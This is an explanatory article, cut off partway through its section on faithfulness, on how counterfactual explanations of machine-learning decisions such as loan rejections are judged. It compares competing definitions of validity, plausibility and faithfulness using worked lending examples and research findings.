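# Evaluating counterfactual explanations: what plausibility and faithfulness mean, and why neither has a standard metric

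## What a counterfactual explanation is, and why changing the prediction is not enough

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input to a machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to give another output. In the usual example, a bank's credit model rejects a loan applicant, and the bank explains, "Had your debt been lower, we would have approved the loan." The bank has identified a change to one fact about the applicant that would have reversed the decision, without disclosing anything about the inside of the model.

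Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the common definition of a counterfactual explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which they wrote with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in view. They defined it as a statement that a model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. They borrowed from philosophy the notion of the closest possible world, which differs from ours as little as possible while having a different outcome. They intended these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They did not intend them to convey the model's internal logic, because a modern network may contain millions of interlocking variables, and a layperson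 can do very little with a description of them.

### What makes one counterfactual better than another

The factual, x, is the applicant's real record, which the model rejected. The target class, y+, is the output the applicant wants, in this case approval. An algorithm called a generator starts from x and searches for an altered record, the counterfactual x′. The counterfactual is valid if the model assigns it to the target class.

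Validity is easy to satisfy, so researchers have added further requirements. Proximity is how close x′ is to x under a chosen distance. Sparsity is about how many features change, and Mothilal, Sharma and Tan measure it by counting them in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019). Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, illustrate sparsity with a landlord in Boston whose house, according to a classifier, is unlikely to sell for $300,000. If repainting the kitchen is enough to change the prediction, advice to repaint the bathroom as well is worse because it adds an unnecessary change.

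Actionability is whether the person could carry out the change. An identical house in New York might sell at the price, but the landlord cannot move it there. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, separate limits on the values a feature can take from limits on whether it can change at all. Age has a minimum and a maximum, and it can only increase. A lender may as well treat it as fixed, since few applicants can wait many years for a loan. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, stress that even changeable features in a model are different from actions in the real world. For example, "lower debt" is an entry in a record, but the applicant still has to find the money to pay the debt down.

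When a model uses features that a person cannot change, that person may have no way to get approved. Ustun, Spangher and Liu give an example in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018). Suppose a model awards one point for each of d yes-or-no features that a person can change, and approves at d points. Another feature, which nobody can change, subtracts more than one point. A person with that feature scores below d − 1 even if they have all d of the others, so no change they can make will bring approval. Valid counterfactuals exist for this person, but all of them alter the fixed feature.

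### The search

Finding x′ is an optimisation problem. In the form that most later papers use, the generator looks for the x′ that minimises

loss(M(x′), y+) + λ · d(x, x′)

where M is the model. The first term, the prediction loss, is large while the model's output at x′ is far from the target class and shrinks as the output approaches it. The second term grows as x′ moves away from the factual. The number λ sets the rate of exchange between them. If λ is very large, the search stays close to x and may never reach the target class; if it is very small, the search gets there but can end a long way from where it began.

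Wachter and colleagues put λ in front of the prediction loss instead, and raised it step by step until the output was close enough to the target. The trade-off is the same, but a large λ now favours reaching the target over staying close to the original input. The search can use the same optimisers as neural-network training, but it adjusts the input instead of the model's weights.

Much depends on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score in the law-school entrance exam, the LSAT. They then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the search assigned race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the oddity moved to the grades: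 one student's counterfactual had a GPA of −1.6 and another's a GPA of 8.4. The distance they recommended is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its own median in the data. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies widely anyway, and summing absolute differences favours solutions that leave most features alone. Under this distance the GPA of all five students in their example stayed where it was. Only the exam score moved and, for the Black students, race.

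### Why there are so many valid answers

The choice of distance matters because many different changes can reverse the same decision. A made-up lender, for example, approves anyone whose income minus half their debt is at least £20,000. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £40,000 falls £10,000 short. They would be approved if they halved their debt, if they earned £40,000, or if they earned £35,000 and owed £30,000. They would also be approved if they earned £1 million and owed £1.96 million. Every combination of income and debt that meets the lender's rule is a valid counterfactual.

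Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. If a pound of income counts the same as a pound of debt and the distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest counterfactual is £10,000 more income. If debts vary three times as widely as incomes and each change is scaled to account for this, halving the debt is nearer. Under Euclidean distance with unscaled pounds, the nearest is £8,000 more income and £4,000 less debt. All three are correct counterfactuals for the same rejection by the same model.

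Real models have more features and less regular boundaries, and counterfactual generators also differ from one another. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, report what several algorithms returned for one refused applicant in a standard Australian credit dataset. One changed only the entry for a bank account, and another changed only the entry for other investments. A third changed all fourteen features, including sex, and a fourth found no counterfactual. They observe that an explainer can bring any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms.

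This gives whoever provides the explanation considerable discretion, which Barocas and colleagues describe as unchecked power. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, a fictional applicant whom a lender's model turns down for a loan. Bob, who works for the lender, tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He has also found that she would have got it had she identified as male, but he does not tell her, even though this explanation changes fewer features, which he claims to prefer. Both explanations are true of the model. In the paper's experiments, cherry-picking often affected the usual quality scores less than the ordinary variation among valid counterfactuals did, so an auditor could hardly detect it. Wachter and colleagues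 had already warned that although a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that it did not.

### Why fidelity cannot choose between them

Fidelity, the degree to which an explanation agrees with the model's predictions, cannot show which of several valid counterfactuals is truest to the model, because they all have the same score. It is informative for methods such as LIME, which fit a simple substitute model around the input being explained, because the substitute can be wrong. A counterfactual generator submits x′ to the model itself and accepts it only if the model returns the target class. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that every valid counterfactual therefore has full fidelity by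 construction. This includes both of Alice's explanations and the advice to earn £1 million and owe £1.96 million.

Altmeyer and colleagues illustrate the point with handwritten digits. They trained a simple neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, to an accuracy above 90 per cent, without special steps to make it robust or improve its uncertainty estimates. They then used three generators to turn a correctly classified image of a 9 into a 7.

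- **Wachter** follows the method of the 2017 paper, adjusting the pixels directly to reduce the prediction loss while paying a penalty for distance from the original.
- **Schut**, from the paper with the Boston house, repeatedly changes whichever pixel has the most influence on the prediction loss until the model is confident of the target class, with no distance penalty.
- **REVISE**, which Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, trains a separate generative model on the data, searches within that model's compressed representation of an image, and decodes the result back into pixels.

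The network gave all three results a very high probability of being a 7, but they look quite different. The Wachter image is almost indistinguishable from the original 9, as expected when the only penalty is on distance. The Schut image looks like an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a classifier. The Schut method was intended for models with good uncertainty estimates, and its original experiments used ensembles of networks, but this network did not provide such estimates. Only the REVISE image looks like a 7 that a person might have written.

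This example covers one digit and one network, so it doesn't support a general ranking of the generators. It does show that fidelity misses something, because the explanations are plainly different even though their fidelity is equal.

The REVISE image looks more like a real 7, and for some purposes it may be the better explanation. But REVISE relies on a second model, which has learned from the data what digits look like, and the resemblance may owe more to that model than to the classifier. The Wachter image looks odd, but it shows that a change almost too small to see makes the network classify a 9 as a 7. Proximity to the original input doesn't settle which explanation is better either. Across their wider benchmarks, Altmeyer and colleagues found that counterfactuals closer to the original input tended to do worse on both realism and agreement with what the model had learned.

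### The two questions that remain

A counterfactual is plausible if the altered input could occur in the world, and faithful if it shows how the model actually works. A valid counterfactual may lack either property.

Plausibility is easy to judge by eye in a picture of a digit but harder in a row of financial data. Joshi and colleagues compared recommendations for a client whom a credit model expected to default. An earlier method, designed to change few features, recommended raising the most recent payment from 80 to 6,010, which they considered unrealistic. Their own method, REVISE, was meant to keep its suggestions realistic. Applied to a neural network, it proposed a record in which the most recent bill, about 2,060, was higher than the largest bill of the last six months, about 1,549, a contradiction they acknowledge.

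Faithfulness requires more than Wachter and colleagues promised. A statement that lower debt would have changed a decision can be correct and still give a poor idea of what the model has learned about debt, or about borrowers who repay.

Which question matters more depends on what the applicant wants to do. An applicant who plans to reapply needs a target that a real borrower could reach, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know what the model relied on. Alice was told only about income and years of work, so she knew of no grounds for complaint.

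The second case matters directly in European law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a customer whom a mobile-phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information the company later gave her showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to the opposite conclusion.

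The Court ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR entitles a person in her position to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, chiefly so that she can challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step meets this requirement. The judgment allows the national court to accept a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have led to a different result, as sufficiently transparent and intelligible. The press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that such information "could in particular be appropriate". Neither text obliges a lender to provide counterfactuals, and the judgment gives no rule for choosing among the many valid ones.

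## What plausibility means

Plausibility rules out valid counterfactuals whose records could not occur. Researchers agree on this but disagree about what a counterfactual has to resemble. The most formal definition is also hard to apply to a single applicant.

### The formal definition

Altmeyer and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2024. They write p(x|y+) for the true distribution of inputs among members of the target class, and they call a counterfactual plausible if

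x′ ∼ p(x|y+)

The symbol ∼ means "is a random draw from". If the target class is borrowers who repay, p(x|y+) describes how incomes, debts, ages and years of employment occur together among those borrowers. Nobody knows this distribution. A lender has only a sample, which is limited to people it has lent to.

The definition uses the true class rather than the class the model predicts. If a model mistakenly approves a record that is typical of defaulters, the record is a valid but implausible counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues say that applicants who follow the advice should end up with profiles like those of people who actually repaid.

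Suppose a 22-year-old with one year of employment applies for a loan. The lender's model approves anyone with at least five years of employment, so it turns her down. A generator produces a counterfactual by changing only her years of employment, from one to 15. The model approves this record, but a 22-year-old with 15 years of employment would have started work at seven. No real borrower looks like that, so the counterfactual doesn't meet the definition of plausibility.

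Two other counterfactuals are valid for her. One is a 36-year-old with 15 years of employment, and the other is a 22-year-old who left school at 17 and has five years of employment. Assume the lender has plenty of reliable borrowers of both kinds. Whether these records are plausible depends on which definition of plausibility we use.

### Five rival meanings

*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) counts a counterfactual as plausible if its feature values lie anywhere within the data distribution and are not outliers. The result can depend on whether the check covers each feature separately or the whole record. An age of 22 and 15 years of employment are both common, so checking one feature at a time would accept a record that combines them, even though that combination is impossible. Checking the features together should reject it.

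Even a check on the whole record does not account for the target class. A 22-year-old with five years of employment and debts several times her income may be common among defaulters. She is not an outlier, and the five-year rule approves her, but she does not resemble the people who repay. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) therefore uses the density of the target class instead of the density of all the data, because a dense region may belong to the class the applicant is trying to leave.

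Plausibility can mean that a counterfactual lies near people like this applicant. The formal definition compares the counterfactual with all repayers, but the applicant may care only about those who share the features she cannot change. The relevant distribution is then p(x|y+, age = 22), which excludes the 36-year-old. Each feature held fixed leaves fewer borrowers to compare with.

Altmeyer and colleagues make a related allowance in *Counterfactual Training*, which trains a model by contrasting counterfactuals with real members of the target class. Where a feature such as age is fixed, they replace the real member's value with the counterfactual's, so the model incurs no penalty for a difference in that feature. This differs from comparing the applicant with other 22-year-olds, because it can recreate the impossible record. For example, changing the age of a 40-year-old repayer with 15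 years of employment to 22 produces a 22-year-old who has worked for 15 years. They acknowledge that treating features separately is a simplification, because features correlate.

Plausibility can also mean that a counterfactual is reachable through populated regions of the data. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double their salary, but who may first have to learn new skills. It argues that the steps needed to reach a counterfactual matter as well as the counterfactual itself. The paper compares four valid counterfactuals for one person. A is the nearest and B lies well clear of the decision boundary, but few real records resemble either. C and D both lie in dense regions. C is closer to the starting point, but a sparse gap separates the two, so the paper recommends D, which is connected to the starting point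 by a continuous band of real records.

Their algorithm, also called FACE, builds a network in which each past record is a node and nearby records are linked. The length of a link is the distance between the two records multiplied by a weight that rises as the data between them thin out. A standard search then finds the shortest path to a record that the model approves with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region. Every destination is a real record, so FACE would not tell the applicant to have 15 years of employment at age 22 unless the lender's files contained such an error. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) still uses this idea, adding up the negative log-likelihood along the whole path to penalize stretches through unlikely regions.

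However, a path through past data links records of different people, so it does not show that any one person could follow it. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, point out that advice to become three years younger passes the path test, because people one and two years younger with the same features are common. FACE lets its user forbid such steps, and Poyiadzi and colleagues call knowledge of which steps to forbid essential. The user has to supply that knowledge because the density of the data does not contain it.

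Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a different path, from the counterfactual to a training example. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it, without crossing a decision boundary, to a training example that the model correctly assigns to the same class. The aim is to exclude isolated regions where the model's classification has no support from training data. The path may still pass through regions that contain no data.

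To see how common such pockets are, they sampled points around each test example, out to the nearest correctly classified example of another class. They grouped the points that the model assigned to that class into connected clusters, and looked for clusters that no chain of points linked to a suitable training example. Between 29 and 81 per cent of the test examples had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and the model, with the highest figure coming from a dataset on criminal reoffending. The frequency depends heavily on the model. A logistic regression, for example, has no isolated pockets by design, so all its counterfactuals are justified.

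The five-year rule has no isolated pockets either. Starting from the 22-year-old with 15 years of employment, we can raise the age to 40 without leaving the approved region and arrive at a real borrower who repaid. The impossible record is therefore justified in this sense. The criterion detects a fault in the shape of the model's decision region but is a poor test of whether a person with a given record could exist.

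Mahajan and colleagues argue that statistical constraints cannot determine whether a counterfactual is feasible, because it must also respect causal relations. Their example is advice to get a master's degree without growing older. The resulting record is likely, since other people of the same age hold the degree, but the applicant cannot earn one without spending years on it. They therefore change the distance that the generator minimises. For a feature that other features cause, they measure how far its new value lies from the value predicted from its causes, rather than from its old value.

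Causal relations can also make a change easier than it looks. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves applicants if their salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. The usual counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30 per cent of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to the applicant's balance, which is worth another $15,000 in the score, so a salary of $85,000 is enough.

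*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that the causal relations are often unknown in practice, so developers must estimate them from data or obtain them from experts. Developers can easily write down simple rules such as "age only increases", but not a full causal model of household finances.

In one sense, a counterfactual is plausible if it seems believable to a person, so plausibility depends on the audience. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe plausible counterfactuals as ones that people would find realistic, comprehensible and suitable as explanations. They show that developers have tied this aim to three different properties: closeness to the original input, membership of the data distribution, and resemblance to a prototype of the target class. Most did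 so on intuition, without asking users.

Elsewhere in research on explanations, plausibility is a property of the explanation rather than the altered input. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which develops a rubric for judging explanations, quotes a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg under which an explanation is plausible if it is convincing about the model's prediction, whether or not it is faithful. The concern that a plausible explanation may be persuasive but false doesn't arise in the same form for a borrower's record, which can be realistic without persuading anyone.

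The three counterfactuals for the 22-year-old fare differently under these meanings:

| Meaning of "plausible" | Aged 22, 15 years employed | Aged 36, 15 years employed | Aged 22, 5 years employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles borrowers who repay | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is not an outlier in the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resembles repayers of the applicant's age | No | No | Yes |
| Is reachable through populated regions | No | Yes | Yes |
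| Is justified by a correctly approved borrower | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is reachable by a causally possible change | No | Yes | No |
| Is believable as a person's record | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column shows why the causal meaning needs separate treatment. A 22-year-old with five years of employment is an ordinary person, and "had you started work at 17, we would have approved you" is a sensible statement about the past. But it is useless as advice, because the applicant will be 26 by the time she has five years of employment. Causal and path-based criteria apply to the change from x to x′, while the formal definition applies only to x′. Karimi and colleagues use "feasible" for what is possible to do and "plausible" for what is believable or realistic. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also separates the two, using "plausibility"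 for records that come from the data and "feasibility" for those with a traversable path.

Altmeyer and colleagues, citing Mahajan and colleagues, write that plausible counterfactuals respect causal relationships. The master's degree example shows that plausibility and causality are less closely connected than this suggests. Real borrowers come from a process that obeys causal laws, so a record that resembles theirs will usually be internally consistent, but the applicant may still be unable to become the borrower it describes.

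### A single record is not a distribution

Even for someone who cares only about the record, the formal definition x′ ∼ p(x|y+) is hard to apply, because it describes how a process produces records. A generator would satisfy it exactly by returning the file of a randomly chosen repayer, whoever the applicant was. But a lender usually has one particular x′ and wants to know whether it is plausible. The definition doesn't settle this, because if x′ has a density above zero, however low, the process could have produced something like it.

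Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, illustrates the difficulty with coin tosses. A fair coin produces 0000000000 as often as 1100010100, about once in a thousand attempts, yet ten zeros look less like the result of fair tosses. If the coin is slightly biased towards 1, the most probable long sequence is all 1s, but anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. Theis concludes that probability is the wrong measure, because it measures how likely a record is if the assumed process produced it, and we want to know whether that process did produce it.

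In practice, researchers replace the random draw with a threshold. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, follow earlier work by Artelt and Hammer and require

p(x′|y+) ≥ τ

where τ is a minimum density. They set it at the median density of the training data. This gives a clear answer for every record, but it is a demanding standard: by the definition of a median, about half the real records used to set the threshold would fall below it. A lower threshold would admit more of them, along with more oddities. Nothing in the original definition says where to put it.

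Altmeyer and colleagues restated their own definition in 2026. A counterfactual is now plausible if

P(x′ ∈ X|y+) = 1 − δ

where X|y+ stands for the conditional distribution of inputs in the target class and δ is some small value. The restatement replaces "is drawn from" with "belongs to, with high probability", which is closer to what a lender can check. It leaves three things open.

A record can belong to a set, but X|y+ is a distribution, so someone has to decide which region of it counts as inside. Requiring the region to contain, say, 95 per cent of the target class is a natural criterion, but infinitely many regions meet it, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For a standard normal distribution, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95 per cent of the draws, and so does everything above −1.64. So does everything outside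 the narrow strip between −0.063 and 0.063, even though that strip contains the densest point.

The source of the probability is also unclear. If a generator always returns the same x′ for the same applicant, that x′ is either inside the region or outside it, so its probability of being inside is 0 or 1. The probability could instead be the share of applicants who receive a plausible record. With δ = 0.05, the definition would then allow one applicant in twenty to receive an impossible one.

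Finally, membership is weaker than the original requirement. A generator that gave every applicant the same ordinary record would pass, even though real repayers differ. Comparing a batch of counterfactuals with a batch of real members can detect this, but the result applies to the batch, not to the counterfactual that any one applicant receives.

### The densest record may be an untypical one

A density threshold assumes that denser means more plausible. In data with many features, this assumption can fail badly.

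In a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution, the 100 features are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every feature equals its mean, but almost no draws fall near it. A draw's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 100 squared features, each of which averages 1, so a typical draw lies about √100 = 10 units away. About 95 per cent of draws lie between 8.6 and 11.4 units away. The density at the centre is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the density at a distance of 10.

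This happens because there is very little volume close to the centre and much more further out, enough to outweigh the lower density there. Almost no borrower is exactly average in a hundred respects at once. The effect is already strong with ten features, where fewer than one in 5,000 draws lie within one unit of the centre, compared with 39 per cent when there are two features.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspect that this is why some image models behave strangely. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher density to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images, but it never generated anything that looked like a house number. They propose to test whether an input has a typical density instead of a high one:

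| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε

Here H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over draws from the distribution, and ε is a tolerance set using held-out real data. For the normal distribution above, the test accepts points in a shell of radius about 10 around the centre and rejects the centre itself.

This removes one error but introduces another. A record with 99 features exactly at their means and one feature ten standard deviations above its mean lies exactly 10 units from the centre, so it passes the typicality test, but no lender will ever see such a borrower. Theis uses images to make the same point, that the test constrains the overall size of the deviations but not their pattern. The test is useless for sequences of fair coin flips, because they all have the same probability and therefore all pass. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the idea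 of a typical set is difficult to extend beyond simple cases such as independent features, and the features of loan applicants are not independent.

Theis argues that the right quantity is the randomness deficiency,

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

where K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A thousand heads in a row have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the first term is 1,000, but a very short program can print them, and U is large. An ordinary sequence of a thousand tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so the two terms nearly cancel. U therefore separates sequences that density and typicality cannot. Unfortunately no algorithm can compute K in general, so Theis offers the formula as an ideal against which to judge practical methods.

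A lender needs to worry about the centre only if it takes "plausible" to mean "looks like a typical draw", as the formal definition suggests. A borrower who is average in every respect is rare but not impossible, and she might be a reasonable target for an applicant. The record with one enormous deviation is implausible under any definition, but a density threshold set at or near the median is unlikely to reject it, because its density equals that of ordinary borrowers.

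### Density depends on the units

Another problem, which arises even with a single feature, is that the densest value depends on the scale used to record it. Suppose that repayers' incomes follow a log-normal distribution, so that their logarithms are normally distributed. Let the median be €40,000 and the standard deviation of the logarithm be 0.8. If the lender records income in euros, the densest income is 40,000 × e^(−0.64), or about €21,100. If it records the logarithm of income for the same borrowers, the densest value corresponds to €40,000.

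This happens because density measures probability per unit, and a logarithm stretches low incomes apart and squeezes high ones together. For an invertible transformation f of one feature, the rule is

density of f(x) = density of x ÷ |f′(x)|

For the logarithm, f′(x) = 1/x, so the density on the log scale is the density in euros multiplied by x. Switching to the log scale therefore raises the density at higher incomes relative to lower ones.

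Switching from euros to a log scale can reverse a judgement of plausibility. In euros, the density at an income of €15,000 is about twice that at €60,000, but on the log scale the density at €60,000 is nearly twice that at €15,000. The densest region that contains 95 per cent of repayers also changes. It runs from about €3,000 to €150,000 when density is measured in euros, and from about €8,300 to €192,000 when it is measured on the log scale. A counterfactual with an income of €5,000 therefore passes only in euros, and one with an income of €170,000 passes only on the log scale.

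Le Lan and Dinh prove that this is a general problem. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how the data is represented. Density breaks this principle because a suitable invertible transformation can make it equal everywhere, so that neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any record. Transformations can also give the records almost any ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, they can even swap the densities of an ordinary record and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Better density estimates will not help, because all of this holds even for a perfect model of the data.

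Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that deliberate tampering is rare, but developers routinely take the logarithm of income or choose whether to record a debt in euros or as a share of income. They usually make these choices to help the model predict, without considering how they affect plausibility.

The 2026 restatement avoids part of the problem, because the probability that a borrower falls in a given region is the same in any units. But someone still has to choose the region, and which region is densest depends on the units.

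Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in ratios of two densities, since a change of units affects both in the same way and cancels out. The user must then say what the alternative is: if this record did not come from the target class, where did it come from? The obvious alternative for a lender, all applicants taken together, does not work. By Bayes' rule,

p(x|y+) ÷ p(x) = P(y+|x) ÷ P(y+)

The right-hand side measures how strongly a record points to repayment, and even a very strange record can point to it strongly. A more useful alternative might be artificial borrowers made by shuffling each feature separately among the repayers. Shuffling would produce some 22-year-olds with 15 years of employment, and the real data contain none, so the ratio could be used to detect these impossible records. It could not be used to detect an age of 300, because neither the real nor the shuffled data contain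 one. Choosing any alternative means guessing what kind of error the generator will make.

### A small change or a typical member

Counterfactual explanations began with the idea of the closest possible world, but the closest world in which the model gives the desired output usually lies just across the decision boundary, where members of the target class tend to be scarce. *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025) describes this pattern for clustered data. As a counterfactual moves inward from the boundary, the density of the new cluster rises and that of the old one falls. The paper's method lets the user set how far inward to move with a "plausibility factor". Altmeyer and colleagues show the same effect in a conventionally trained loan model, whose counterfactuals bunch together near the boundary and away from most of the borrowers who repaid.

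The definition of plausibility can change how much an applicant has to improve. Suppose a credit score averages 0 among defaulters and 4 among repayers, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the model approves anyone above 2. An applicant who scores 0 needs to gain just over 2 points, but only about 2 per cent of repayers score that low. If plausibility means lying within the central 95 per cent of repayers, a score of 2.04 is enough and the extra effort is negligible. If it means reaching the median density of repayers, the applicant needs 3.33, a change two-thirds larger than the minimum. The formal definition literally describes a random draw from the repayers, which would require a gain of 4 on average, twice the minimum.

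There are good reasons to ask for more than the minimum. Poyiadzi and colleagues warn that models are less reliable where data are sparse, especially close to a decision boundary. An applicant who follows the advice exactly may get the loan and then default, which would leave her worse off than if she had been refused. But every additional point takes her more effort, and *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* notes that a threshold set too high can make the counterfactual impossible to reach. People seem to favour typicality when they create counterfactuals themselves. Delaney and colleagues found that they make larger edits to images than most algorithms do, moving them towards a prototype of the new class.

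Many generators look for the smallest change that meets a density threshold. If the nearest valid record lies in too sparse a region, the search moves toward denser data only until it reaches the threshold. The applicant then receives a record that is just typical enough to meet the developer's standard for plausibility.

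## What faithfulness means

A realistic counterfactual can still misrepresent the model. A lender might tell a rejected applicant to become like a borrower who earns £50,000 and repays her loan. Such a borrower is realistic, but the explanation may hide another factor that the model uses.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the general definition that most later work cites. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, whether or not people find it convincing. They call convincing explanations "plausible", and a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which learns to produce reasons that sound right even though nothing ties them to the model that made the prediction. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction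 that a defendant will reoffend could mistake a persuasive but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning.

They conclude that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who could recognise the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that highlight content words and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications, adds that when an explanation looks odd, people cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

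Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means someone can always find an input where the two disagree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about methods that describe a model's internal activity in words, takes the same view and proposes scoring a description by the proportion of its counterfactual predictions that are correct.

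The definition does not specify what counts as a model's "reasoning". Jacovi and Goldberg raise this question, but answer it only by collecting the assumptions behind other researchers' tests. One of these is that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. Whether to accept this assumption matters a great deal for counterfactuals, because some interpretations of faithfulness depend only on the model's decisions, while others consider how the model reaches them.

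### A lender that relies on postcode

Suppose a lender tells its customers that it bases its lending decisions on income. In fact, its model awards one point for every £1,000 of income and 20 points for living in a favoured postcode, and it approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns £35,000 and lives outside the favoured postcodes has 35 points, so the model rejects her.

The lender tells her, "Had you earned £50,000, we would have approved you." This is true, but the lender does not mention that she would also have had 55 points, and the loan, on her present income if she had lived in a favoured postcode. Is the income counterfactual faithful?

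### Validity alone

On the simplest reading, any valid counterfactual is faithful. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) takes this view of the counterfactuals in its system, which uses a language model to explain the choices of a separate model. It calls a tool "inherently faithful" if running the model being explained settles whether the tool's central claim is true. A counterfactual search qualifies if it checks its results against that model. The income and postcode counterfactuals are both faithful on this reading.

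One test in Jacovi and Goldberg's list gives this reading some support. The test counts an explanation as unfaithful if the explanation leads to different decisions from the model's. An invalid counterfactual fails the test, but passing it does not show that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

A stricter definition of validity doesn't reveal the model's use of postcode either. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish weak validity, where the new values change the decision for this applicant, from strong validity, where they change it whatever the other features are. An income of £50,000 is strongly valid because the model approves it in every postcode. A favoured postcode is only weakly valid, because someone there who earns £20,000 has only 40 points and is refused. Requiring strong validity therefore rules out the postcode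 counterfactual and keeps the income one, which conceals the role of postcode. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can always return an answer if its counterfactuals must be strongly valid and use only values that differ from the applicant's own.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates language models on clinical questions, distinguishes faithfulness from validity. A faithful explanation cites facts that really support the model's current answer, while a valid counterfactual identifies a realistic change that would make another answer more appropriate. The paper advises against combining the two in a single score because they test different abilities, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

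### Changing the features that the model relies on

Another reading requires a counterfactual to change the features that the model relies on. In its weak form, it only forbids changes to features the model ignores. "Had you earned £50,000 and used another phone company" is valid, but the lender's model ignores phone companies. The weak form therefore rejects this counterfactual, but accepts one that changes only income. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) warns that if we judge a feature's importance by how often it changes across counterfactuals, without also requiring that few features change, we cannot separate the features the model uses from those it does not.

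A stronger form of faithfulness requires the counterfactual to change the features that decided the case. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar requirement in US credit law, under which a lender must disclose "the actual reasons for denial" and may not omit any principal reason. They point out that a counterfactual can give an applicant useful advice without telling her which other features counted against her.

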